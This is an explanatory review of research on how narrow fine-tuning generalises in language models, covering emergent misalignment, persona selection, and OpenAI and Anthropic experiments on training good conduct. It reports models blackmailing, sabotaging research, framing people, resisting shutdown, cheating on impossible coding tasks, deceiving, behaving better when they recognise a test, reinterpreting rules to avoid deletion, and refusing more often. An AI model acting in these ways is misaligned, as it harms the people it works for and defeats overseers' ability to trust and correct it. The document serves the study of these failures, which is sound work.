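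On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. Its first experiments also showed a nearly instant recovery, but most of it came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the lengths were matched, the models could still switch between aligned and misaligned behaviour, but less easily than it first appeared.

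### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a model learns to portray many characters, each with traits that tend to go together. The assistant is one such character, but pretraining does not settle what its traits are. Each training example is evidence about them, since some characters would be more likely than others to give that reply to that prompt. Training therefore shifts the model towards the characters who fit the examples, and so towards their other traits too, including ones that no example showed.

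A toy calculation shows how quickly this could happen. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the model's starting odds are 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious and not an ordinary helper. Suppose also that a malicious character is twice as likely as an ordinary one to write each insecure program in the training set. This factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio. If every example counts as separate evidence, the odds after *n* examples are

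(1/1,000) × 2^*n*.

After ten examples they are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. After 20 they are more than 1,000 to 1.

The controls fit this explanation well. When a user asks for insecure code for a class, an ordinary helper is as likely to write it as a villain is, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. The calculation also explains why a persona to which the model initially assigns a very low probability can still become dominant after fairly little training.

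But the examples fit another character equally well, an assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise decent. This "only in code" character is as likely as the general villain to write each insecure program. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, and the odds between them stay at their starting value however many insecure programs there are. In the table, the villain's starting odds against the ordinary helper are fixed at 1 to 1,000, while those of the "only in code" character vary.

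| Starting odds of "only in code" against the ordinary helper | Chance of the general villain after 10 examples | After 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 51% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 100 | 8% | 9% |

If pretraining text contains many villains but hardly anyone who is malicious only when writing software, the first row is closer to the truth and narrow training will have broad effects. The narrow training set doesn't determine which row is closer.

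Other data can help distinguish a general villain from a character who misbehaves only in code. Bad examples from several fields are evidence against the second character, and Nadaf found that a fixed number of bad examples caused more broad misalignment when he spread them over four fields. Good health advice is evidence against a general villain, but a character who misbehaves only in code would also give it. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that a model they had repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than one they had repaired with secure code.

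Clarke and colleagues made the point most directly, in an experiment with bird names. They put the name Michael in front of each request that was answered with an archaic bird name. When trained on 600 of these examples alone, their two small models gave nineteenth-century answers to Michael at most 10% of the time. They then added 20,000 examples in which other users asked the same question and got bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to more than 70% in both models and stayed low for everyone else. The added examples had shown that the archaic answers depended on the user's name rather than on the question. What a model learns from an example can therefore depend on what else is in the training set.

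Real training is messier than the toy example. If six thousand similar programs had each supplied separate evidence, GPT-4o would almost certainly have become a villain, but it gave bad answers in only a minority of cases. The programs probably repeat much of the same evidence. The strength of the evidence also varies by subject. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, some broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was bad, but with code it took three quarters.

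### When the broad lesson is the easier one

A different explanation relies on the mechanics of optimisation rather than on characters. Suppose that a model already has an internal direction that makes its advice more harmful on any subject. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice changes the weights to make the training answers more probable, and strengthening this direction makes all of them more probable at once. To confine the harm to medicine, the model would need an extra mechanism that checks whether the question is medical. The training set has no questions on other subjects, so this check would not improve the fit. The general change is then smaller or more stable than the narrow one, and training reaches it first.

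Soligo and colleagues argue for this view in "Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard" (2026). Drake and Eberstadt report that Soligo's team found that the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one.

The two explanations are more similar than they seem. The starting odds in the toy calculation stood for how plausible each solution is under the model, but they could equally stand for how easily training can reach it. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suggested measuring that difficulty in bits of evidence. Odds of 1 to 1,000 are then a barrier of about ten bits, and each example with a likelihood ratio of 2 supplies one bit. The optimisation account also predicts that the training method should matter, even when the data stay the same.

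Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method can affect how much narrow training changes unrelated behaviour. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code in two ways. With a LoRA correction, which allows only a limited change to the weights, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When every weight could change, 0.3% were. They think that adopting a misaligned persona is an easy shortcut when training can change the model only slightly, while full fine-tuning can build the narrow skill directly. However, training on bad medical advice led to about 22% misaligned answers even with full fine-tuning, perhaps because bad medical advice is much more similar to general harmfulness than insecure code is.

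The size of the adjustment can't fully explain which solution training reaches, though. If full fine-tuning reaches the narrow solution only because it can make large changes, penalising those changes should bring back the broad one. Drake and Eberstadt tried penalties of several strengths, and the rate never rose above about 1%. Their results come from one model family, and some come from a single training run, so they are stronger evidence against simple versions of the theory than for a new one.

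### How much of this is a persona?

One critic, commenting on Marks and colleagues' post, objected that persona selection could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless or untrained and mean no harm, so if GPT-4o had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said that it had correctly inferred a bad programmer with good intentions. Marks and colleagues replied that the training examples look malicious because they insert security holes for no apparent reason. The critic disagreed, having seen plenty of honest programmers do the same, but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

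In the toy calculation, this dispute is about the likelihood ratio, which nobody measured before the experiment. The critic's request for predictions made in advance is fair.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) do make such predictions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, and they reject the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's internal space. After fine-tuning on bad data, closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Recasting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content reduced the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

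They also found no single "evil" direction common to all misaligned models. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were highly similar (0.77), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse. When the researchers told a model to be evil, its answers showed no trend with distance, so fine-tuning on bad data is not the same as switching the model into an evil role.

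This is strong evidence against a complete switch of character, but weaker evidence against persona selection as Marks and colleagues state it. They describe a range of possible personas, whose probabilities also depend on the conversation, so a prompt that resembles the bad training data could bring out the bad persona more often. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Across 120 fine-tuned models, new behaviour spread more widely when the training prompt had put the model in a state close to its default persona.

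A result from Drake and Eberstadt is harder for any of these explanations to account for. When they pushed a model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, broad misalignment roughly doubled, from about 24% to about 50%. Changing the persona directions does change behaviour, but researchers can't yet reliably predict how.

### From economics to everything else

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used training data that a company might plausibly choose, unlike insecure code or obsolete bird names. They wrote 200 questions about economics and three sets of answers in dry academic prose, one with a right-wing emphasis, one with a left-wing emphasis and one balanced. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set.

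The right-wing set moved the model's answers to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects, and the left-wing set moved them to the left. Even answers about holidays and food shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The model also became more extreme than its training data. When Graham and colleagues asked neutrally what it thought of various groups of people, 28% of the right-wing model's answers contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's. The model's score on grade-school mathematics changed by at most a point.

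More ordinary datasets had similar effects. A set of 62 business and finance questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, caused about three quarters of the shift. Fifty answers about workplace policy moved the model left almost as far as the left-wing economics set did.

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in a prompt. This produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did on economics, but much less of it on other subjects, at least for the right-wing set. They conclude that a prompt can give a quick preview of the direction in which fine-tuning will shift a model, but not the size of the shift. The comparison is slightly unequal because fine-tuning used 50 to 200 examples rather than five.

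Some of the effects are hard to explain by a worldview. The right-wing models preferred turning right at a fork, stirring clockwise and the starboard side of a ship. These preferences don't follow from conservative economics, so part of the spread may come from looser associations between words. The size of the effect also depends on the model and the test. In Google's open Gemma 3, the right-wing shift was about a fifth as large. On an independent survey of political opinions, GPT-4.1's score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-wing training and to 0.07 after left-wing training. These changes are small, but they are in the expected directions and don't depend on another model's judgement.

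### A lever that is hard to aim

In all these cases, a small amount of training changed the model's behaviour in situations the examples didn't cover. This should be possible if claims (b) and (c) are true, though here the change was mostly for the worse. Some researchers find this encouraging, because a model could hardly become bad in general unless it had already connected many kinds of bad behaviour, and presumably many kinds of good behaviour too.

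So far, there is stronger evidence that narrow training can spread harmful behaviour than that it can spread good behaviour. Wang and colleagues' repairs show that good examples can also have broad effects, but they returned GPT-4o to a state that OpenAI's own post-training had already produced. Jain and colleagues found something similar in small models, where a little more training removed a thin wrapper and the old behaviour came back. Making a model better than it was before is harder, and researchers have begun to attempt it by using RL to train beneficial traits.

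Developers can also change unrelated behaviour without noticing. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked unremarkable but made the model less honest, which no one discovered until after release. Ye and colleagues automatically generated 6,575 datasets of this sort. Each reads like ordinary training data but causes one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown.

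Machine-learning researchers who were asked which behaviour each of 64 datasets would cause were right 63% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The datasets came from a search for effects that are hard to foresee, so people might do better with typical ones. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, which suggests that the data contain clues that people miss.

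## Does good behaviour taught in one setting carry over to others?

If training on bad medical advice can make a model behave worse in unrelated settings, training on good medical advice might make it behave better in them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published large experiments along these lines in 2026. OpenAI used RL to reward good conduct in realistic conversations, and Anthropic fine-tuned a model on written examples of good conduct. In both cases, behaviour improved in settings that the training did not cover.

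### Rewarding good traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training an OpenAI model to show 15 "beneficial traits". These include truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about irreversible harm, and fairness that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A few, such as fitting a lot of practical value into a short answer, are closer to ordinary helpfulness.

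A language model wrote the training conversations. For each one, it received a description of a trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, law, engineering or creative writing, and had to invent a case where neither refusing nor simply agreeing would be a good response. In one, a user writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier is real. In another, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In the turmeric case, the assistant should plainly withdraw the claim and offer only what the user can check.

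These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL data, and the rest was a standard mix. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mix. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 out of 1 and the baseline scored 0.406. This improvement was expected, because the model had trained on very similar conversations.

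The more interesting results come from 53 evaluations that other people had built, or that OpenAI had built for other purposes. They cover deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and much else. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, with a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points over the whole set. With this many tests, some differences will look significant by luck, so Jagadeesh and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

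*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ (*k*/*m*) × α,

where α is the share of false positives one is willing to accept among the results that pass. The *k* smallest p-values then count as significant. With 53 tests and an α of 0.05, for instance, a 33rd result passes only if its p-value is at most 0.031. Thirty improvements passed the correction, and so did three declines.

In one example of the difference, a user wanted to improve a program that detects attacks on people's identity, and the tests required only a high accuracy score. The baseline's solution was to return a fixed score without training anything. The trait-trained model proposed inspecting the data and training a real classifier.

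### From health to code

Since the training conversations covered 12 domains, some of the outside tests may have resembled them. The researchers therefore trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17 of them. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were significant, and the mean gain was 11.3 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues say this surprised them at first and partly inspired the project. It is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and the narrow training was a small part of a normal RL run rather than a special fine-tuning set.

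The most striking gain was on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Conversations about medication contain no unit tests to cheat on, so this gain is hard to explain by overlap in subject matter. A score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On the misalignment questions that Betley and colleagues used in their work on insecure code, the score rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

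In the coding result, the baseline's score of 0.136 was measured after its own RL, not before. Ordinary RL can teach a model to cheat, so the health conversations may have prevented some of that learning instead of making the model more honest than it was at the start. That would still be useful to a developer. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. In the run with all 12 domains, the score on impossible coding tasks rose about as much as in the health-only run, but on another measure of cheating in such tasks, the rate fell only from 49.7% to 47.3%.

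Transfer also worked in the opposite direction. A model trained on the trait conversations but no health or science examples did better than the baseline on health and mental-health evaluations, including some that use criteria written by physicians.

To test whether the improvement came from the conversations themselves, which are harder and more varied than the average RL task, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait rewards had produced significant gains on seven of them. The improvement therefore depended on what the rewards favoured, not just on exposure to difficult ethical situations. This is the best control in the study, but none of the ten evaluations involved cheating at code, so it doesn't cover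 the most surprising case of transfer.

The error bars in these comparisons reflect variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs, so luck could have affected any single run. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because three different models trained with trait rewards improved, while the one trained with generic rewards stayed close to the baseline.

### What do the higher scores measure?

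The trait-trained model refused more often, which can make a model look better on safety tests. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in representative everyday chats. On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance, it got a perfect score but refused 40% of the time, up from 7%.

The researchers compared the two models again using only the prompts that neither had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with a mean gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of the 20 evaluations measure the traits that the model was trained on, and these raise the average. The mean gain is about 0.20 on those seven and about 0.06 on the other 13. There was almost no difference on two tests of deception and scheming. The score for avoiding deceptive reasoning went from 0.613 to 0.610, and the anti-scheming score went from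 0.549 to 0.551.

Leaving out refusals probably makes the comparison too strict in some cases. If a scenario invites a model to deceive someone, refusing may be the right response, and removing those prompts excludes some of the trait-trained model's best behaviour. Still, a developer who wants a model to carry on with its work honestly should be less impressed by the results on scheming than by those on health advice.

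A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so the improvement is not confined to artificial prompts. But its mean gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with an implied mean of about 11.5 on the other 37. Test recognition may explain part of the difference, but it could equally arise because real conversations contain fewer chances to misbehave, which leaves less room for improvement.

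Trait training showed no sign of reducing ability. The trait-trained model scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a test of software engineering. The software gain is odd, since the training replaced ordinary data with ethical conversations. If the trait rewards made the model more careful in general, some of its gains on alignment tests may come as much from care as from good values. For example, higher factual accuracy may reflect more care, since a model can make factual errors without being deceptive.

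Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that many kinds of aligned behaviour depend on a few underlying tendencies, so that strengthening one tendency improves them all. They looked for these tendencies in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If there were a single strong tendency, a model that ranked high on one evaluation would usually rank high on the others. The average rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was only 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is more than chance would produce (shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029), but it fell to 0.063 after they removed the part general ability could explain. The rankings did not match closely even between two tests of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

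These correlations don't contradict the training results, because they describe how 13 released models happen to differ, while the experiments show what happens when someone deliberately pushes one model in a particular direction. But the correlations make it risky to infer good behaviour on one kind of test from good behaviour on another. Good behaviour on different tests seems to have a real but rather small shared component, at least among these models. The trait score had a correlation of 0.85 with factual accuracy, but its correlation with the alignment tests averaged 0.25.

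### Does the behaviour survive pressure?

The experiments also tested how easily a prompt could undo the good behaviour. When each conversation began with a prompt describing a careless and misleading medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell about half as far, from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt describing a careful adviser helped both models by the same amount, so the trait-trained model was still responsive to instructions.

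Harmful fine-tuning gave an even larger difference. Training on bad medical advice made both the trait-trained model and a model that had not been through RL much worse at health, as intended. But on a set of general questions about alignment, the trait-trained model lost only 0.07, while the other lost 0.46.

However, this comparison does not show that the trait rewards were responsible. The comparison model had no RL, while the trait-trained model had the full run, 95% of which was standard RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that RL of any kind might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change. To separate the effect of the trait rewards from that of RL in general, they would need to give the same bad advice to the baseline from their other experiments.

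### Why safe chat did not mean safe action

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged tests. The safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, training in other skills might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have left a gap, where the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave.

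Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that the safety training left a gap, since it had been almost entirely chat. When they ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, as one would expect if the training encouraged good behaviour but covered the wrong situations. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. The researchers infer that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

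This is plausible, but it does not fully rule out side effects from other training. The RL runs behind the diagnosis used only tasks aimed at harmlessness and left out the coding and other work that makes up much of a real training run.

The persona calculation in the previous section can explain this gap. A character who is decent only in conversation would produce the same chat transcripts as one who is decent everywhere, so no amount of chat data can distinguish them. Good behaviour will spread to new settings without further training if pretraining has made the character who is decent everywhere more plausible, but not if stories about AIs with access to company email have made the other one more plausible.

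On this reading, even a superficial change to the chat data might help. Kutasov and colleagues took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and added descriptions of software tools that the model could call. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it. When they mixed these tasks with the ordinary ones, the model improved faster on the staged tests, by a small but significant amount. The result resembles the experiment with old bird names, where extra examples changed what the model's behaviour depended on. Here the extra examples showed good conduct when tools were available, even though the model didn't use them.

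The improvement could have come from the tool descriptions or from the system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The tasks with tool descriptions also had longer and more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Adding the situations missing from training helped only a little in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate scenarios, closely resembling the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They kept only the responses in which the AI didn't take the unethical option. As described above, training Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses lowered its average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15% across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

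One sample helps explain why this had so little effect. An AI that schedules boat repairs is about to compete with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The AI mostly discusses the rival's safety record and its own goals, then briefly says it won't sabotage the rival because that would compromise its integrity. Other responses ignored the temptation. Many kinds of character would ignore an opportunity for blackmail, including one that hadn't noticed it, so ignoring it is weak evidence about the assistant's values.

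The researchers next added an instruction when generating the responses and removed it before training. The most effective version described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, works openly within the rules and argues against rules it considers unjust, but leaves the final decision to people. In a sample response generated with this instruction, the AI notes that altering performance records would be falsification, finishes its urgent work and objects through proper channels. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the difference was not due to quantity. Increasing this data from about 29 million tokens to 85 million lowered the rate to about 1%.

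Neither including reasons in the responses nor using the larger dataset improved results on the broader audit, in which one AI model generates situations to test another for many kinds of misconduct.

### Giving advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset, "difficult advice", put the user in the difficult position. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. In one randomly chosen example, the user is a cybersecurity architect for a power grid. Staff there must approve any automatic defence that might affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, a rule adopted after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers have begun to exploit the approval delay, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what went wrong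 in the earlier incident, suggests separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and points out that faster approval might solve the problem without giving the automatic defences more authority.

The assistant in this example has no goal of its own, no tools and nothing to gain. Even so, training on three million tokens of such conversations reduced misbehaviour on the staged tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, about 28 times as much data. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader audit, where near-copies had not helped.

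Claude did most of the work of producing the data, in a series of steps:

1. Claude reads Anthropic's constitution, a long description of the character and values that the company wants it to have, along with a summary of the behaviour that worries the researchers. It lists relevant principles.
2. For each principle, it invents kinds of request and then particular scenarios.
3. It drafts a system prompt and a user's message.
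4. It revises the draft to sound more like a real person, who would seldom give their name or explain everything in tidy paragraphs.
5. It answers the message under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A fresh copy of Claude reads the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Kutasov and colleagues then left out individual steps. Without revising the user's message, they found that misbehaviour after training was 2%, within the margin of error of the full process. Without the last step, rewriting the answer, it was 19%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from rewriting the answer, and training on advice that hadn't been rewritten was hardly better than no training.

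Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised these answers, and was then fine-tuned on them. It could already produce answers good enough to train on when it was given the constitution and a chance to revise. After fine-tuning, it behaved better even without the constitution or revision. This is good evidence for claims (a) and (b), that the model already had the knowledge and that a modest amount of training can make a model act on what it has learned.

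The evidence for claim (c), that the behaviour holds in unfamiliar situations, is a little weaker than the change of setting suggests. The pipeline began with a description of the failure the researchers wanted to fix, which was the assistant's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests. The advice data therefore share the tests' moral theme, though they differ in format and in the assistant's role. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets and judged them by these tests, which tends to favour data that happen to suit the tests. The broader audit helps check for both problems, though it was an older version and Anthropic also built it.

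### A near-perfect score on a familiar test

Anthropic used the near-copies in training two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the system card, a report published with the model, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from Anthropic's suite of staged tests. Earlier Claude models had often resorted to blackmail after acknowledging that it was unethical.

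But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that was never trained on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5's low misbehaviour scores on the test had made it look better behaved than it was elsewhere.

Some of the success depended on recognising the test. On 100 scenarios very similar to the training data, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it said it might be in a test more than 80% of the time. Anthropic then suppressed internal representations linked to fiction, fakery and testing. In the worst case, the model misbehaved in 8% to 9% of the scenarios, close to the 11% of the older Sonnet 4. Suppressing random representations had no such effect. In scenarios about sabotaging research, the same intervention raised misbehaviour only to a few percent, compared with over 40%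 for Sonnet 4, and in a set about financial crime misbehaviour stayed at zero. Recognising tests therefore explains perhaps most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resemble the training data, but not all of the improvement overall.

Sonnet 4.5's behaviour elsewhere probably can't be blamed on the near-copies alone. On Anthropic's broad audits, it did much better than earlier models and worse only than later ones. Haiku 4.5, which also trained on near-copies, had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour of any Claude model until Opus 4.5 came out. Released models differ in hundreds of ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of the effects of near-copies.

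Opus 4.5 was instead trained on user requests in which unethical behaviour would be a convenient solution, much like the advice data. It still remarked on tests. According to Anthropic, an early snapshot did so less than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training the model did so about as often. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a prompt also taught it to consider that the motive might be a test. Training on thoughtful answers may have this weakness in general. However, suppressing the relevant representations made less difference this time. Misbehaviour rose slightly on the blackmail test and did not change on the other two.

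Anthropic has since stopped treating these scenarios as its main evidence about such risks. It withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios, according to a passage from the system card reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's blog. A perfect score on a well-known test has become hard to interpret, whatever data the model was trained on.

### Reasons, or better answers?

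The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments used different methods, models and tests, so their percentages are not comparable. Looking at what each comparison changed is more useful.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues: trait rewards or generic rewards | The criteria for reward | The conversations and their share of the data | Significant gains on 7 of 10 tests with trait rewards, none with generic ones |
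| Jagadeesh and colleagues: health conversations or standard RL | 5% of the data, with its rewards | The other 95%, computing power and starting model | 17 of 19 non-health tests better |
| Kutasov and colleagues: near-copies with or without an added instruction | The text of the responses | The kind of scenario, and the fact that the AI resists | About 3% misbehaviour with it, 15% without |
| Kutasov and colleagues: advice with or without the final rewrite | The text of the answers | The process for writing prompts and first drafts | About 1% misbehaviour with it, 19% without |
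| Kutasov and colleagues: advice or near-copies | The situation, the assistant's role, the answers and the amount of data | The model and the tests | About 1% with 3 million and 85 million tokens respectively |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The AI did the right thing in both sets of near-copies, but the set with more ethical reasoning worked much better. After training on difficult advice, the model reasoned differently in the blackmail test. In one transcript it considers five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. Before training, a typical response called blackmail a grey area and went ahead with it because the stakes were high.

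But the added instruction changed more than the reasons. It asked for openness, respect for rules and deference to people, all of which can affect what an AI does as well as how it explains itself. Claude may also have learned less from the first set of responses. They were its own ordinary answers with the bad ones removed, so training on them may have mostly reinforced what it already tended to do, whereas the instruction produced answers it would not normally have given.

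The advice experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that reasons alone are enough. The first drafts of advice about ethical dilemmas presumably contained plenty of reasons, since advice is mostly explaining the considerations. They also came with an instruction to follow the constitution, but they still left misbehaviour at 19%. The rewrite must have added something the drafts lacked. Its purpose was to bring each answer closer to the constitution, so the most likely addition is better judgement about what to recommend.

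"Response quality" is therefore the safer description of what helped, as long as it means quality by some standard of conduct. OpenAI's generic-reward run suggests that being more helpful in general isn't enough, even in conversations full of ethical difficulty. Good reasons may well be part of quality in that narrower sense. They could even be the most important part, because they show which features of a situation the assistant responds to, and a model has to learn this to behave well in new settings.

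None of these experiments varied the reasons alone. Doing so would mean taking the near-copy responses that reduced misbehaviour to 3%, deleting only the sentences that explain why the AI resists, and training a model on what remains. If that model did about as well, the explanations would have contributed little. If misbehaviour rose back to around 15%, Anthropic's interpretation would be much stronger.

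## Can reading about values first make later training go further?

Developers can make a small amount of training more effective by improving the examples, or by keeping the same examples and changing the text the model is trained on beforehand. For the second approach, they can have a language model write articles, reports or stories about how AI systems behave, or about the values they want their own model to have. They then train their model on these synthetic documents in the same way as on ordinary pretraining text, usually before fine-tuning.

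Reading about values first might help because a small set of examples usually has several possible explanations. In the earlier calculation about personas, examples that fitted two personas equally well did not change the odds that pretraining had set between them. Documents about values could change those odds beforehand, so that the model learns something broader from the same examples.

### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

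In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this idea using cheese preferences. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that favoured the same cheeses, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. They then trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on synthetic documents about a different spec.

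Both copies were fine-tuned on the same chats, in which the assistant says, for example, that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the documents must have caused the difference.

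Models that read the documents and then had general instruction training, without the cheese chats, generalised less well to new subjects. One plausible reason is that the documents describe an AI with certain values, while the chats give the model evidence that it is that AI.

The documents also had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the study. Mentioning both in the same documents was not enough. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* gives similar advice, based on adapting the method to Gemini 3 Flash. The team got better results after it began to plan, for each document, why the action described would follow from the trait, though it changed other things at the same time.

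### From cheese to self-preservation

Li and colleagues then tested the method on more serious behaviour, using staged email scenarios like Anthropic's in which a model could try to avoid being replaced by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn chats in which the assistant followed the spec.

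Together, the documents and fine-tuning cut the average rate of misbehaviour from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Neither alone reduced it nearly as much. For comparison, the researchers also tested deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the training examples include written reasoning about the spec. They used only the fine-tuning stage of that method, which left misbehaviour at 14% in Qwen3 and 48% in Qwen2.5.

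Models trained on the documents first also needed fewer fine-tuning examples to match models that weren't. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the examples contained no written reasoning, and about 10 times fewer if they did. The datasets ranged from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, a factor of 64, so 60 is close to the largest reduction the experiment could have measured directly.

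The saving applies only to fine-tuning data, since every model that used the method was also trained on 41 million tokens of documents. It was measured with one training run per setting, and it may not last with more fine-tuning. With enough examples containing written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Misbehaviour approached zero either way, so it would take harder tests to tell whether the documents still made a difference.

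The chats are very different from the tests, but the documents are closer because they discuss self-preservation at length, and the tests measure whether a model will do harm to preserve itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can act on a principle after reading an explanation of it, but weaker evidence that it will behave well on matters its spec does not cover.

### Reasons or more rules?

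The Anthropic experiments in the previous section could not separate the effect of good reasons from that of better answers. Li and colleagues came closer by comparing three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third was as long as the second but broke each rule into more detailed ones. They used the same amount of training text for all three.

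Explanations and extra rules both reduced misbehaviour, so part of the benefit of explanations may come from saying more about what the rules mean. But explanations were better than extra rules at preventing models from reinterpreting their rules to justify causing harm. For example, The Decoder describes models arguing that their own deletion would be an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations.

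However, explanations may not help much when later training rewards the wrong behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an open OpenAI model a constitution through documents, fine-tuning and RL, then used further RL to reward it for breaking the constitution's rules. The resulting models learned to break the rules whether or not the constitution had given reasons for them. After one kind of RL, they were also more likely than the original model to argue that their rules did not cover the request. The reasons were rather odd, since one constitution justified avoiding harm by saying that it helps America stay ahead in AI, so models given better reasons might be harder to train to break the rules.

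### Does the model act on what it has read?

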